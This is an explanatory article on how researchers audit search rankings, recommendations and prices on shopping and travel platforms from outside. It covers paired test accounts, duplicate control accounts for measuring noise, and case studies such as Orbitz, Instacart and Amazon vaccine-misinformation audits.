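# Auditing search and recommendation rankings on shopping platforms from outside: how paired-account measurement works and where it fails

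## What an outside audit of a shopping platform measures

An outside audit of a shopping platform is a test of an online shop by people who cannot see its code, such as academic researchers, journalists and consumer groups. They send the shop the requests a customer would send, store the responses, and study which products appear, in what order and at what price. Their main technique is paired-account measurement, in which they send the same request at the same time from two or more accounts that differ in one chosen respect, and compare the results. If an account on a phone and an account on a desktop computer both search for "ladders" at the same moment and get different ladders, the phone may be the reason. Most of the work in an audit goes into finding out whether the chosen difference caused the different results.

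### What the shop decides by algorithm

Amazon is a convenient example because it makes nearly every kind of choice that auditors study. *Antitrust, Amazon, and Algorithmic Auditing* (Dash, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) describes the main ones. A search for a desk lamp returns organic results, which the ranking algorithm places, mixed with sponsored results, which appear because a seller won an auction for the slot. A recommendation algorithm fills panels of related products. When several sellers offer the same lamp, Amazon's software picks one seller's offer as the default, and the main purchase buttons select that offer. Amazon used to call this the Buy Box and now calls it the Featured Offer. A separate page lists all the sellers with their ratings.

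The default seller is easy to overlook because the product on the screen stays the same whoever gets the sale. In a consumer-fraud complaint against Amazon, the Arizona Attorney General (2024) said that nearly 98% of purchases go through the Buy Box. This is a plaintiff's figure, but sellers would still have reason to compete for the default position if the share were much lower.

Assistants narrow the choice further. Customers don't want to hear a smart speaker list fifty lamps, so those who shop by voice are offered far fewer products. Amazon's assistants are now widely used. *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon counted more than 400 million Alexa for Shopping customers over twelve months.

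General chatbots give shopping advice too. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) put 117 real shopping questions to ChatGPT, to Google's chatbot Gemini and to Google Search, where they collected the AI Overviews (AI-written summaries that Google adds to many results pages). ChatGPT stated a preference in the first person, such as "my pick would be", in 79% of the answers that recommended a product, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. An auditor can measure how high a product ranks on a results page, but for an answer like ChatGPT's, it matters more whether the product is mentioned at all.

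### Why outsiders test these choices

Platforms usually keep secret which factors feed their algorithms and how the algorithms combine them. Independent auditors can therefore only choose the inputs and observe the outputs, which *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) calls black-box access.

The outputs are worth measuring because position affects sales. Justia Verdict (2012) quotes Barney Harford, then chief executive of the travel site Orbitz, as saying that 90% of customers booked a hotel from the first page of results, 50% booked one of the top five, and 25% booked the first. These numbers overstate the effect of position because a travel site tries to put the hotels people want at the top, and those hotels would sell well from lower down too.

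Shuffling the results separates the two effects. *Learning to Rank for Maps at Airbnb* (2024) reports that randomly reordering the top results of ordinary searches can reduce the company's bookings by 8%, which shows that position in the list matters, while the same shuffle applied to pins on a map made no difference. *The Power of Rankings*, an analysis of a field experiment at the travel site Expedia, finds that a hotel's position affected whether shoppers looked at it, but not whether they bought it once they had looked. The average effect of a position was $1.92, less than earlier studies without random ordering had estimated. A high rank therefore mostly brings attention, which can be enough for a seller because customers rarely buy products they haven't opened.

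A shop can also use the effect to help its own brands, though establishing that it does so takes careful argument. *Auditing the Grid-Based Placement of Private Label Products* (2024) describes a test in which survey participants shopped from results pages of Amazon and the Indian platform Flipkart, shown either in their original arrangement or in random order. Amazon's own brands drew more orders in the original arrangement, while the difference for Flipkart's own brands was marginal.

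### The Orbitz report

The subject became famous through a June 2012 article in the Wall Street Journal. Mattioli's *On Orbitz, Mac Users Steered to Pricier Hotels* reported that Orbitz had begun to show different hotels to Mac users. The company had found that they spent $20 to $30 more a night than PC users and were 40% more likely to choose a four- or five-star hotel. The average booking on the site was around $100 a night.

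The newspaper ran its own searches. Hotels on the first page of results for Miami Beach were about 11% more expensive on a Mac than on a PC, and those for Baton Rouge were 13% more expensive. Results for Las Vegas, Orlando, Philadelphia and Boston were the same on both. The Mac search for New York also showed more expensive hotels, but only after the first 20 results. Orbitz executives confirmed the experiment and stressed that they did not charge different users different prices for the same room. They also said that location, a user's history on the site, and a hotel's popularity and promotions affected the results more than the type of computer did. Hotels that paid for placement had the top slots regardless of these factors.

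Stanford CIS's *Orbitz Asks* reports that Orbitz told USA Today the differing offers appeared only on a "recommendations for you" screen, which users saw after clicking on a hotel. This account is hard to reconcile with the first-page differences in the Journal's searches.

The 2012 comparison would also have been weak evidence on its own. *Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites*, by Hannak, Soeller and colleagues at Northeastern University, tested 16 shopping and travel sites in spring 2014 and is the source of much of the method used today. The team confirmed by hand that Orbitz returned hotels in a partly random order. If Orbitz already did this in 2012, two identical PCs could also have received different first pages, and Mattioli's article mentions no second PC. The story holds up because the executives admitted the practice, which Orbitz dropped after a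 month, but auditors can rarely count on an admission.

### Steering, discrimination and personalization

Orbitz used price steering, which Hannak and colleagues define as showing two users different products, or the same products in a different order, for the same query. Price discrimination means showing two users different prices for the same product. Economists use the term neutrally, including for student discounts and coupons. The 2014 team found a mild case at the travel site Cheaptickets, where logged-in members got different prices on about 5% of hotels, on average $12 lower.

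Steering is possible because shops seldom sort by price unless the customer asks. They sort by "best match" or a similarly vague measure, and no outsider can say what the correct order would have been. The definition of steering, as written, does not mention the price of the products that move up. Yet when Hannak and colleagues found that the travel site Priceline reordered hotels according to a user's past clicks and bookings, they did not call it steering, because the new order had no relation to price. In practice, they used the word only for reorderings that move more expensive or cheaper products up the page. Readers of an audit therefore need to know which sense it uses.

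Personalization is the wider term. Hannak and colleagues count a difference in results as personalization if the cause is something attached to the user's request, such as a cookie, a login, the type of browser or device, or the internet address.

Their example of a difference that does not qualify involves two data centres. Large shops run copies of their site in several places, and the copies do not always agree. Suppose two people search for "laptops" from identical browsers, and the shop's network happens to send one request to a data centre with an up-to-date catalogue and the other to one that lags by a few minutes. The two people see different laptops. But if the requests had gone the other way round, the results would have changed places too, so nothing about either person made the difference. (If the network had picked the data centre by the user's internet address, the case would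 be less clean.)

An audit can establish personalization in this sense without showing that anyone at the company intended it. The 2014 team found that Home Depot showed mobile users almost entirely different products from desktop users on most days, and more expensive ones. The team acknowledged that this might be a by-product of separate mobile and desktop versions of the site, with no rule to charge phone owners more, but still counted it as personalization because the device consistently triggered it.

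### Three ways to collect the data

The simplest method is a crawl, in which a program with no login or history requests pages and saves them. *Scaling up Search Engine Audits* (Ulloa, Makhortykh and Urman, 2021) describes such a system for eight web search engines. The software wipes cookies and other stored data after each query and starts every search routine at the same moment on all machines. Crawls scale well and other researchers can repeat them, but they show only what a new visitor sees, so they can't detect whether a shop treats its regular customers differently. Sites also try to block automated visitors. The Russian search engine Yandex blocked the crawler after so few requests that the team settled for the first page of its text and news results.

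In a panel study, by contrast, volunteers or paid participants search from their own accounts, which carry years of real history, and researchers collect the results they see. Hannak and colleagues paid 300 people a dollar each to run searches in their own browsers, and found signs of personalization on nine of the 16 sites. They could not tell what had triggered it, because participants differed in too many ways at once and the cookies the team logged were mostly random strings that revealed nothing about a person's past.

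A more recent panel had the same strength and weakness. For Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), three advocacy, consumer and media organisations had volunteers fill identical baskets on the US grocery platform Instacart, for the same store at the same time, and send in screenshots. About 74% of the items appeared at more than one price, and some shoppers saw prices up to 23% higher than others did. This is strong evidence that prices differed between real customers. But only 193 of the 437 participants sent in usable data. The other submissions had missing screenshots, the wrong size of cereal box or a Target store in the wrong city. The volunteers were also not a representative sample of Americans. The researchers found no pattern in who paid more by age, race, gender, income or past use of Instacart. The panel had detected a programme of price tests, and Fortune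 (2025) reported that Instacart said it was ending the programme that December.

Test accounts, also called sock puppets, give researchers the control that a panel lacks. Researchers create the accounts themselves, so they can make two that differ only in, for example, the browser. Hannak and colleagues used such accounts to trace personalization to particular features on seven sites. But test accounts behave less like real customers. To simulate a preference for cheap hotels, the team clicked on or booked the cheapest one every night for a week, which is a clear signal but not how people travel. At general retailers, they could not build a purchase history without buying goods and returning them.

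Morosini and colleagues complain that scripted accounts tend to be "flat". In a study of the social network X, they used a language model to run 1,120 accounts with written personas, so that each account reacted to what it saw. This makes the accounts' behaviour richer, but it is still invented.

Panels and test accounts work best together. A panel can show whether real customers get personalized results, and test accounts can then show what triggers the personalization, though they do not always find the trigger. In the 2014 study, real users of Sears and Newegg got results that none of the features tested on the accounts could explain.

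### Why two people and one search are not enough

If two friends run the same search side by side and get different results, that does not prove the shop treats them differently. As in a panel, the friends differ in device, history and much else, so even a real effect would have no clear cause. The larger problem is that their results can differ for reasons unrelated to either of them.

Chatbots are an extreme example. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues compared lists of recommended products with the Jaccard index, which is the number of items two lists share divided by the number of distinct items across both. It ranges from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists. When the researchers put the same question to ChatGPT repeatedly, from fresh logged-out sessions, the product lists scored only 0.178 on average. That was not significantly different from the overlap between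 ChatGPT and AI Overviews. Someone who asked each system once would find few products in common and might conclude that the two companies favour different brands, even though ChatGPT's own answers to the same question differ from each other by about as much.

The score is somewhat too low because the researchers counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as two products, and because they ran the repeats hours apart, when the web may have changed in between. The two friends' comparison would have the same problems, so neither makes it more reliable.

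Auditors call all differences that the tested feature did not cause noise. The main sources are these:

- Products sell out, return to stock and change price, so the results for a query can change within minutes.
- Data centres hold copies of the site that do not match.
- Some shops shuffle results on purpose. In an Expedia dataset that *Two-Sided Prioritized Ranking* (2025) uses, about 30% of the searches had randomly sorted results, which allows analysts to separate the pull of a position from the appeal of the hotel in it.
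- Platforms run tests of their own, in which they assign users to groups and show each group a different version of the site.
- An earlier search, click or cart addition can change the results of a later request. This is carry-over, and to avoid it the researchers behind *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube's recommendations in Kyrgyzstan, used each test account only once.
- Taxes and other regional differences affect what a shop displays, which matters when the two searchers live in different places.
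- There may be causes that nobody outside the company knows about.

Careful timing and a shared internet address remove some of this noise. They don't remove noise from causes the auditor doesn't know about, but the auditor can measure how much noise remains by duplicating one of the accounts and checking how much the two copies' results differ.

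## The duplicate control account: measuring noise before claiming a difference

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a shop shows Safari users different prices from Firefox users. The auditor can send the same search from both browsers at the same moment and compare prices, but they may differ because the shop is testing two versions of its site and each request landed in a different one. Hannak and colleagues, who use this example, add a third request that copies the Firefox one exactly. If the two Firefox requests get different prices, the browser can't be the reason. Over many searches, the auditor learns how often prices differ for reasons other than the browser.

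The first Firefox request comes from the reference account, the plain account that auditors compare every other account with. The twin is a copy of the reference account. The Safari request comes from a treatment account, which differs from the reference account only in the feature under test. In the 2014 paper, the reference is called the "comparison" and the twin the "control". With a twin, the auditor doesn't need to know where the noise comes from, because an outdated data centre or a shuffled results page will cause differences between the twin's results and the reference account's about as often as between those of any other pair.

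The method began in web search. *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2017) describes experiments from 2012 and 2013 in which 200 Google users and 100 Bing users ran searches alongside two fresh accounts. A user's results were more likely to differ from a fresh account's than the two fresh accounts' results were to differ from each other, by 11.7 percentage points on Google and 15.8 on Bing. The team also used scripted browsers to test DuckDuckGo, which promises not to personalize, and saw no noticeable personalization. A positive result would have cast doubt on either the method or DuckDuckGo's promise. Other precautions came from research on advertising, where Guha, Cheng and Francis, in *Challenges in Measuring Online Advertising Systems*, had looked for measures that hold up when ads vary greatly between page loads.

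### Real shoppers and two bare searches

For the 2014 study, Hannak and colleagues recruited 300 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They assigned 100 people each to general retailers, hotels and rental cars, and chose 20 searches for each site. Searches for the department store JCPenney included "pillows", "sunglasses" and "chairs". For travel sites, they combined ten cities, from Miami to Bangkok, with stays of four and eleven days.

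A session took about 45 minutes and ran as follows:

1. The participant sets the browser to send all traffic for the shops under study through a proxy, a relay computer that the researchers control.
2. The participant opens a page on the researchers' server. A script on the page runs the searches in the participant's own browser, 15 seconds apart, so each shop receives any cookies it has left there in the past.
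3. Whenever the proxy sees one of these searches, it fires off two identical searches from a scripted browser without cookies. One serves as the reference and the other as the twin.
4. All three requests go to the shop at the same time, from the same internet address and to the same server address.
5. The researchers save all three pages of results.

The total difference between the participant's page and the reference page combines noise with the effects of the participant's cookies and browser. Any difference between the twin's page and the reference page is noise. The researchers never compare two participants with each other, so they don't have to separate the effects of the many ways two people can differ. But every request reaches the shop from Boston, so the shop can't react to where the participant lives.

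### Subtracting the noise

The rule for combining the two comparisons is a subtraction:

excess = D(user, reference) − D(twin, reference)

Here D is any distance between two lists of results, a number that is 0 for identical lists and grows as they differ more. It could be the share of products whose prices differ, or 1 minus the Jaccard index. In their slides, Hannak and colleagues state the rule as "Difference - Noise = Personalization".

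In an example with invented numbers, each search returns ten products, and D is the number of the reference account's products missing from the other account's list.

| Search | Missing from the user's list | Missing from the twin's list | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pillows | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Sunglasses | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Chairs | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Lamps | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Without the twin, an auditor would report that a quarter of the user's products differ, unaware that about one product in ten can be attributed to noise. Subtracting the noise leaves an excess of 1.5 in ten. One search isn't enough to measure this, because the twin's results can differ from the reference more than the user's do by chance. This happened in the sunglasses search, where the excess was negative.

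The size of the excess also depends on the distance measure. In the pillows search, the user and the reference share 7 of 13 distinct products, so their Jaccard index is 0.54 and their distance is 0.46. The twin and the reference share 9 of 11, for a distance of 0.18. The excess is therefore 0.28, compared with 2 in 10 by the simpler count. Excesses from two studies can be compared only if both studies used the same distance measure.

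Subtracting the twin's distance from the user's gives a summary, not an exact split into noise and personalization, because distances between lists don't simply add. Suppose a stock change removes the tenth product from the twin's list, while the user's cookies lead the shop to replace that same product on the user's list. Both lists now differ from the reference by one product, so the excess is zero even though the shop personalized the user's results.

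Errors of this sort tend to make the excess too small. To see why, imagine the list that the user's request would have received without the user's cookies and other particulars, and call it the plain list. For many distances, including 1 minus the Jaccard index, going from one list to another by way of a third can never be shorter than going directly:

D(user, reference) ≤ D(user, plain) + D(plain, reference)

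Over many searches, D(plain, reference) and D(twin, reference) have the same average, because each compares two requests with the same set-up, subject to the same noise. Subtracting this average from both sides of the inequality leaves the excess on the left and D(user, plain), the real effect of personalization, on the right. On average, the excess can therefore be smaller than the real effect but not larger. Hannák and colleagues also call their web search figures a lower bound.

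This argument requires that the user's request differ from the reference only in ways that count as personalization, a condition the web search study did not fully meet. Google rejected encrypted searches that came through a proxy, so the participants' searches were unencrypted while the two scripted accounts used encryption. Because both scripted accounts were encrypted, comparing them could not reveal any effect of encryption, and any such effect was counted in the excess. The team ran a pilot with three automated browsers to estimate the size of this effect. Two encrypted browsers received nearly identical results, with a Jaccard index of 0.998, while the index for an encrypted and an unencrypted browser was 0.95.

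The team concluded that encryption made less difference than noise did. Its numbers support this for the order of the results, but not for which results appeared, where the noise was close to zero. Some of the 11.7 points may therefore come from encryption. But Google said it switched off some personalization for unencrypted searches, which would have made the figure too low.

The shopping study had a possible weakness of the same kind. Both bare searches came from a scripted browser. If a shop showed suspected robots different prices from people, the twin and the reference would have matched each other and differed from every participant. The results make this unlikely as a general explanation. Depending on the site, only 2% to 12% of participants saw different prices on more than 0.5% of products, whereas separate prices for robots should have produced differences for nearly all of them.

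### What the real shoppers saw

The Orbitz results show most clearly why the twin is needed. Participants' hotels had an average Jaccard index of 0.85 with the reference account's, and so did the twin's. On average, then, participants' hotels differed from the reference no more than the twin's did, but without the twin, the 0.85 would have looked like mild personalization. At Sears, Walmart and Priceline, by contrast, participants' products overlapped less with the reference account's than the twin's did. At Newegg, the main difference was in the order of the products.

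On Expedia and its sister site Hotels.com, the reference and the twin hardly ever matched because the company was running its own experiments. With that much noise, the team could not draw any conclusion about personalization from the participants' results.

Prices varied less than rankings. On most sites, fewer than 0.5% of products had inconsistent prices. The share was higher on Home Depot, Sears and many of the travel sites, reaching 3.6%, and participants there saw more inconsistencies than the twin did. Some prices for hotels and cars differed by hundreds of dollars. In one example, both bare searches showed a hotel at $565, while the participant's search showed it at $633.

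Where prices differed, participants on average saw the higher ones. This is odd because, in the study's other half, the only features that changed hotel prices lowered them. Participants who got personalized results on one site also often got them on others, especially travel sites, so they may have had something in common that several companies responded to. The team checked their browsers and operating systems and found no pattern.

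The paper says that nine sites personalized in its abstract, but eight in its introduction. Its summary of the real-user results lists four general retailers and five travel sites, which supports nine.

Expedia disputed one of these results. Its representatives confirmed that it ran experiments on users but said it did not vary rental car prices by customer. According to Northeastern University's page on the project, the team rechecked its data and again found that altered car prices appeared significantly more often for participants than in the bare searches. Neither side could explain the other's position. None of the team's test accounts triggered different car prices, so the excess had no known cause.

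### One extra account per feature

To look for causes, Hannak and colleagues replaced the participants with accounts of their own. If a feature can take n values, the experiment needs n + 1 accounts, one for each value and one duplicate. Testing four operating systems takes five scripted browsers, two of which report Windows 7, and testing six browsers takes seven accounts. Every day, all the accounts ran the same 20 searches on each site, running each search at the same moment, and the team compared every account with the reference account.

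The test of customer history followed the same rule. On each travel site in the test, one account clicked on the most expensive hotel or car every night for a week and another clicked on the cheapest. A third account booked the most expensive and a fourth booked the cheapest. A fifth neither clicked nor booked and served as the reference, and a sixth duplicated it. The hotels booked averaged $329 a night for the third account and $108 for the fourth, while the hotels clicked on averaged $404 for the first and $99 for the second. The team used separate credit cards and cancelled all the bookings afterwards.

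A single duplicate is enough only if the noise is about the same for every value of the feature. Suppose a shop shuffles results on its mobile site but not on its desktop site, and both the reference account and its duplicate use desktop browsers. Those two accounts will show identical results, so the shuffling on the phone account will look as if the shop chose particular products for phone users. An auditor who suspects this can duplicate the phone account as well.

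Researchers with larger budgets now duplicate every condition. In their audit of X, Morosini and colleagues gave each persona 80 accounts and divided them at random among four conditions, a baseline and three versions with a different age, gender or location. With 20 accounts per condition, one that the platform happens to treat oddly has little effect on the results. In an n + 1 design, one such control account distorts the noise estimate for the whole experiment.

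The 2014 study used this design to compare browsers that had logged in to Cheaptickets, which belonged to the same company as Orbitz, with browsers that had not. Logging in replaced about two of the 25 hotels on a page and moved about one other. The changes were much larger for some cities, such as Bangkok and Montreal, with up to 11 new hotels and 11 in new positions. These changes did not push more expensive or cheaper hotels to the top, but members got discounts of about $12 on about 5% of hotels.

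The site labelled these offers "Members Only", so they were not secret. Orbitz also confirmed them, which showed that the account comparison had detected a real pricing rule, one that affected one hotel in twenty. This makes the method easier to believe where no company has confirmed the result.

At Priceline, accounts that had clicked on or booked cheap rooms got slightly different hotels in a very different order. Accounts that had chosen expensive rooms got much the same results as those that had chosen nothing. Clicking on cheap rooms and booking them had the same effect in two separate accounts, so chance is an unlikely explanation. However, the new order had no relation to price, the team saw no price differences linked to history, and it found no clear reason for the reordering when it checked the results by hand. The slides' summary of the finding, "recognizes cheapskates", therefore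 goes further than the paper does. The experiment established that account history affected Priceline's results in spring 2014, but not what the company was using it for.

### Earlier studies without a twin

Two studies by Mikians and colleagues inspired the Northeastern work. The later one, *Crowd-assisted Search for Price Discrimination in E-Commerce* (Mikians, Gyarmati and colleagues, 2013), gave shoppers a browser extension that sent any product page they chose to 14 computers around the world and reported the price each one received. Over several months, 340 people in 18 countries checked products on 600 sites. The researchers then picked 21 retailers where prices had varied and collected daily prices for up to 100 products from each for a week. At most of these retailers, the highest price for a product was 10% to 30% above the lowest.

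To reduce noise, the team synchronized its requests, repeated them over several days, and discarded any price gap that exchange rates could explain, but it had no duplicate account. Repeating the requests works well against brief disturbances, such as a stock change, because they won't recur every day. It doesn't help when a shop assigns each visitor to a test group and keeps the visitor there, because the same difference then recurs every day and looks like a rule based on who the visitor is.

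The lack of a duplicate control mattered most when Mikians and colleagues turned from location to personal data. They compared Amazon's Kindle ebook prices for three logged-in users and one logged-out browser, at the same time and from the same place. The prices varied, but with no clear relation to login. A second logged-out browser would have shown whether prices varied just as much between two identical requests. Without one, they had to leave the reasons for the variation open.

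In *Who is fiddling with prices?*, Iordanou, Soriente and colleagues (2017) returned to the question with a larger tool that sent price checks through the browsers of about a thousand real users. They found that several retailers charged people in the same country different prices for the same product, and concluded that the shops were running price tests rather than reacting to personal data.

### Single discrepancies

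The method estimates the rate of discrepancies due to personalization, but it can't determine whether personalization caused any particular one. In the invented example above, the user's four lists lack a total of ten of the reference account's products, and the twin's lists lack four. Personalization therefore seems to account for about six of the ten, but the data don't show which six.

The same goes for the $633 hotel, which isn't proof of discrimination even though both bare searches returned $565. A hotel can change its price at any moment, and one request may have reached a server that had received the update while the other two reached servers that had not. Across thousands of results, a few such coincidences will look exactly like discrimination. To strengthen the case, an auditor would have to repeat the search and see whether the same person keeps getting the higher price. Even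 then, that person could be in a persistent test group.

Hannak and colleagues write that a single query is not enough and that they can't attribute any particular discrepancy to personalization, although they captioned the $633 hotel "Example of price discrimination". Popular accounts tend to leave this limit out. *Study*, a Northeastern University news article about the project, describes a shopper who searches for a hammer at Sears while clean accounts run the same search. The article says that if the shopper's results vary more than those of the clean accounts, the shop is discriminating or steering, but a search for one hammer isn't enough to show that.

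Subtracting the noise measured with the twin account removes everything that also happens to the twin, including things customers have good reason to dislike. In the Instacart study by Groundwork Collaborative and its partners, the main finding was that similar shoppers saw different prices. According to Fortune, Instacart described its price tests as a way for retailers to learn what prices customers would pay. If the company assigned those prices at random, a twin would have differed from the reference account as often as any other shopper did. The excess over the noise would have been about zero, and an auditor who reported only the excess would have missed the whole programme. It is therefore better to publish both figures and to investigate the noise when it is large.

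### When an audit finds nothing

Hannak and colleagues produced more than 360 plots from their experiments with test accounts, covering various features and sites, and most showed no steering or price discrimination. They state that their method can identify personalization but can't establish that it is absent.

A shop can respond to features nobody tested. The team had no purchase history at general retailers and did not test location or the page from which a visitor had arrived. Testing features one at a time also misses rules that depend on two of them together, such as a discount for logged-in customers on phones. The tests of login, operating system, browser and history took 22 accounts in total (4, 5, 7 and 6 respectively). Covering every combination of their values would take 3 × 4 × 6 × 5 = 360 accounts before any duplicates. The number would be somewhat lower in practice, because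 some combinations, such as an iPhone browser on Windows XP, don't exist.

Noise is another limit, and it can be a serious one for airline tickets. In *Crying Wolf?*, Vissers, Nikiforakis and colleagues tested 25 airlines in early 2014 after reports that airlines raised prices for returning visitors. They built 66 profiles with different browsers, cookies and browsing histories, and ran them twice a day for three weeks from New York and Leuven, Belgium. To their surprise, they found no evidence of systematic price discrimination.

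The researchers ran the profiles one after another to avoid overloading the airlines' sites or triggering their defences, which made the results less certain. In one of 42 rounds of searches from New York, Ryanair showed some profiles a higher price than others. The timestamps showed that all the profiles with the higher price had searched first, so the price had most likely dropped during the round. At KLM, flights disappeared and reappeared so quickly that no two profiles saw the same sequence of prices over the three weeks. A constant KLM markup for one profile would probably still have stood out, but a small or occasional one could easily have been lost among the changes. The result is good evidence against the claim that airlines in general were steadily charging some kinds of visitor more, but much weaker evidence against small or rare differences.

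Effects can also cancel out in an average. When Morosini and colleagues changed the age, gender or location on their X accounts, the average effect across all personas was mostly close to zero. But the effects differed between personas by more than chance would explain, and the same change could increase a type of content for one persona and reduce it for another. A shop that raised prices for some mobile customers and lowered them for others could likewise look neutral on average.

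A negative result is therefore informative only if the auditor says what the test could have detected. No such experiment can show that a site does not personalize. The auditor can say that logging in changed no more than a certain share of prices for the searches and weeks tested. The auditor can also report how much the reference and the twin disagreed, so that readers can judge how small an effect the test would have caught.

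## Building accounts with different histories

To learn how a shop treats customers with different histories, an auditor has to create those histories, which takes longer than changing a browser. The Priceline accounts that clicked on or booked a hotel every night for a week were an early attempt. In two later studies of Amazon, auditors built histories around health misinformation. The studies addressed nearly the same question with different designs, so comparing them shows which parts of a design matter.

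### Thirteen accounts and no twin

Hussein and Eldardiry (2020), in *Investigating Misinformation in Online Marketplaces*, asked whether customers who look at anti-vaccine products then see more of them. They assembled four sets of 12 products: the most-rated items that promote vaccine misinformation, the most-rated that oppose it, the most-rated neutral items, and a mixture. They used 12 accounts, three for each set: one browsed the products, one added them to a wish list, and one added them to its cart. A thirteenth account only searched and served as the reference.

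The accounts repeated the same day 14 times:

1. At 9 a.m., the 12 accounts with a history to build go through their products and save their Amazon homepage.
2. At 11 a.m., all 13 accounts save their homepage and start on the same 29 queries, running each one simultaneously.
3. After each query, every account saves the results and waits 20 minutes.
4. After the last query, every account saves its homepage again.

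This produced about 526,000 search results and 182,000 homepage recommendations. One person labelled the stance of all 8,566 distinct items as 1 (promotes misinformation), −1 (opposes it) or 0. The researchers then scored each page of results, giving more weight to higher positions. If xᵣ is the stance of the item at rank r on a page of n results, the score is

score = Σ xᵣ(n − r + 1) / [n(n + 1)/2]

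On a page of three results, the weights are 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6. A page with an anti-vaccine book above two neutral ones scores 0.5, and moving that book to the bottom lowers the score to 0.17.

The search scores did not differ significantly between activities or between sets of products. Homepage scores, averaged over the four sets, were 0.163 after browsing, 0.166 after wish-listing and 0.185 after adding to the cart, compared with 0 for the account that only searched. The differences between those three activities were not significant, although the researchers had expected a stronger effect the closer an account came to buying. The stance of the products mattered much more than the activity, and accounts that had browsed, wish-listed or added to the cart products containing misinformation got homepages with more of it.

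The search score compares stances and ignores which products appear, so two accounts could receive entirely different books and still get the same score. The study found no sign that history changed how much misinformation a search returned, but it didn't measure whether history changed the results in other ways. It also had no twin, so the amount of noise in the searches is unknown. The missing twin matters less for the homepages, since noise should not vary with the stance of what an account looked at that morning. A greater weakness of the homepage results is that each combination of activity and set had only one account, and 14 days of homepages from one account are not 14 independent tests.

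### Forty accounts and a noisy default

Juneja and Mitra (2021), in *Auditing E-Commerce Platforms for Algorithmically Curated Vaccine Misinformation*, first searched Amazon without logging in to an account. Their software ran 48 vaccine-related queries for 15 days in May 2020. About 10.5% of the results promoted health misinformation and 9% debunked it.

The August 2020 experiment gave accounts different histories. Each account repeated one of six actions for seven days, using a different book or author each day. It searched for a book; searched for a book and clicked on it; clicked on a book and added it to the cart; clicked on a book and marked its top positive review as helpful; followed a book's author; or searched for a book on Google while signed in with the email address registered at Amazon. An account's books all promoted misinformation, all debunked it, or were all neutral. Two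 accounts were assigned to each combination of action and stance, for a total of 36. Two reference accounts and their twins brought the total to 40.

Each history had two accounts because the bots had to pause between searches to avoid detection, which left too little time for one account to search for all 48 queries under four sort orders in a day. One account in each pair sorted by "featured", Amazon's default, and by average customer review, while the other sorted by lowest price and by newest arrivals. The two accounts are true replicates for homepages, but each sort order has only one account per history.

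In the default order, the reference account and its twin rarely matched. Their Jaccard index was below 0.8, and Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two lists have the same order and around 0 when the orders are unrelated, was below 0.2. The team could therefore draw no conclusion about personalization in that order. In the other three orders, which a customer has to select, the reference and twin agreed closely, and accounts with a history differed from the reference no more than the twin did. The search suggestions that Amazon offers as a customer types also showed little or no personalization. Hussein and Eldardiry's searches may have contained the same noise, but they had no way to detect it.

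The homepages gave clearer answers, and the two studies largely agree on them:

| Action | Hussein and Eldardiry | Juneja and Mitra |
|---|---|---|
| Search only | No change | No change |
| Open a product's page | Homepage follows its stance | Homepage follows its stance |
| Add to wish list | Homepage follows its stance | Not tested |
| Add to cart | Homepage follows its stance | Homepage follows its stance |
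| Mark a review as helpful | Not tested | Homepage follows its stance |
| Follow an author | Not tested | No change |
| Search for the product on Google | Not tested | No change |

In the 2021 study, every action that changed the homepage included a click on a product. Some accounts clicked on products that promoted misinformation, or marked reviews of those products as helpful. By the fourth day, all the recommendations the team examined on these accounts' homepages also promoted misinformation, compared with none for accounts with neutral books. The team did not collect homepages from the reference accounts or their twins, but noise is very unlikely to explain such a large difference.

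Juneja and Mitra had weaker evidence for one of their more striking claims, that Amazon pushes misinformation harder when a customer has shown interest but no intention to buy. Accounts that put anti-vaccine books in their cart had less misinformation on their homepages than accounts that only clicked on them. But adding something to the cart also makes an extra panel appear, "Inspired by your shopping trends", and its contents may have diluted the rest. Two accounts per history are too few to tell which explanation is right. The 2020 study found no such drop, though its averages combine all four sets of products.

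Recommendations on product pages call for similar caution. Accounts that clicked on anti-vaccine books saw more anti-vaccine recommendations on those books' pages, but so did the software that never logged in, so the recommendations evidently depend on the book. On the sixth day, even the page for the book *Reasons to Vaccinate* recommended several titles with misinformation. Accounts with different histories would have to open the same page to isolate the effect of history.

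### Making everything else equal

Histories are comparable only if the accounts started out alike. Both Amazon teams used identically configured machines in one location and ran all accounts on the same schedule. Juneja and Mitra also gave the same age and gender to all the Google accounts they used to sign up. Hussein and Eldardiry report that Amazon had no setting for age or gender.

An account's age can also matter. In their study of X, Morosini and colleagues created accounts at different times to avoid detection, then adjusted their analysis for the hours since each account's creation. A shop audit could also adjust for account age, or it could create all the accounts in one batch and assign the histories at random.

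A reference account also needs a history. In both Amazon studies, it ran the same daily vaccine searches as the treatment accounts. If it had stayed idle, the accounts would have differed in their searches as well as in their clicks and cart additions. The studies therefore measured the effect of clicks and cart additions on an account that already searches for vaccines every day, which may be smaller than the effect on a blank account.

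Neither study reports homepages from before the first action. Chouaki, Nazir and Siby (2026) recorded a baseline in *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube*, which tested whether reading news elsewhere on the web affects YouTube's recommendations. YouTube's homepage recommends nothing to a new visitor, so each browser first watched a sports video, and the team stored the recommendations that followed. The browser then visited 20 news articles and returned to YouTube, once a day for five days. A control group visited no articles.

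With a baseline and a control group, an auditor can compare changes:

effect = (treatment after − treatment before) − (reference after − reference before)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that anti-vaccine books rise from 5% to 20% of the recommendations on a treatment account's homepage. On the reference account's homepage, they rise from 4% to 10% in the same week because a new title is selling well. The effect is 15 − 6 = 9 percentage points. Comparing only the final homepages would give 10 points, one of which was there before the experiment.

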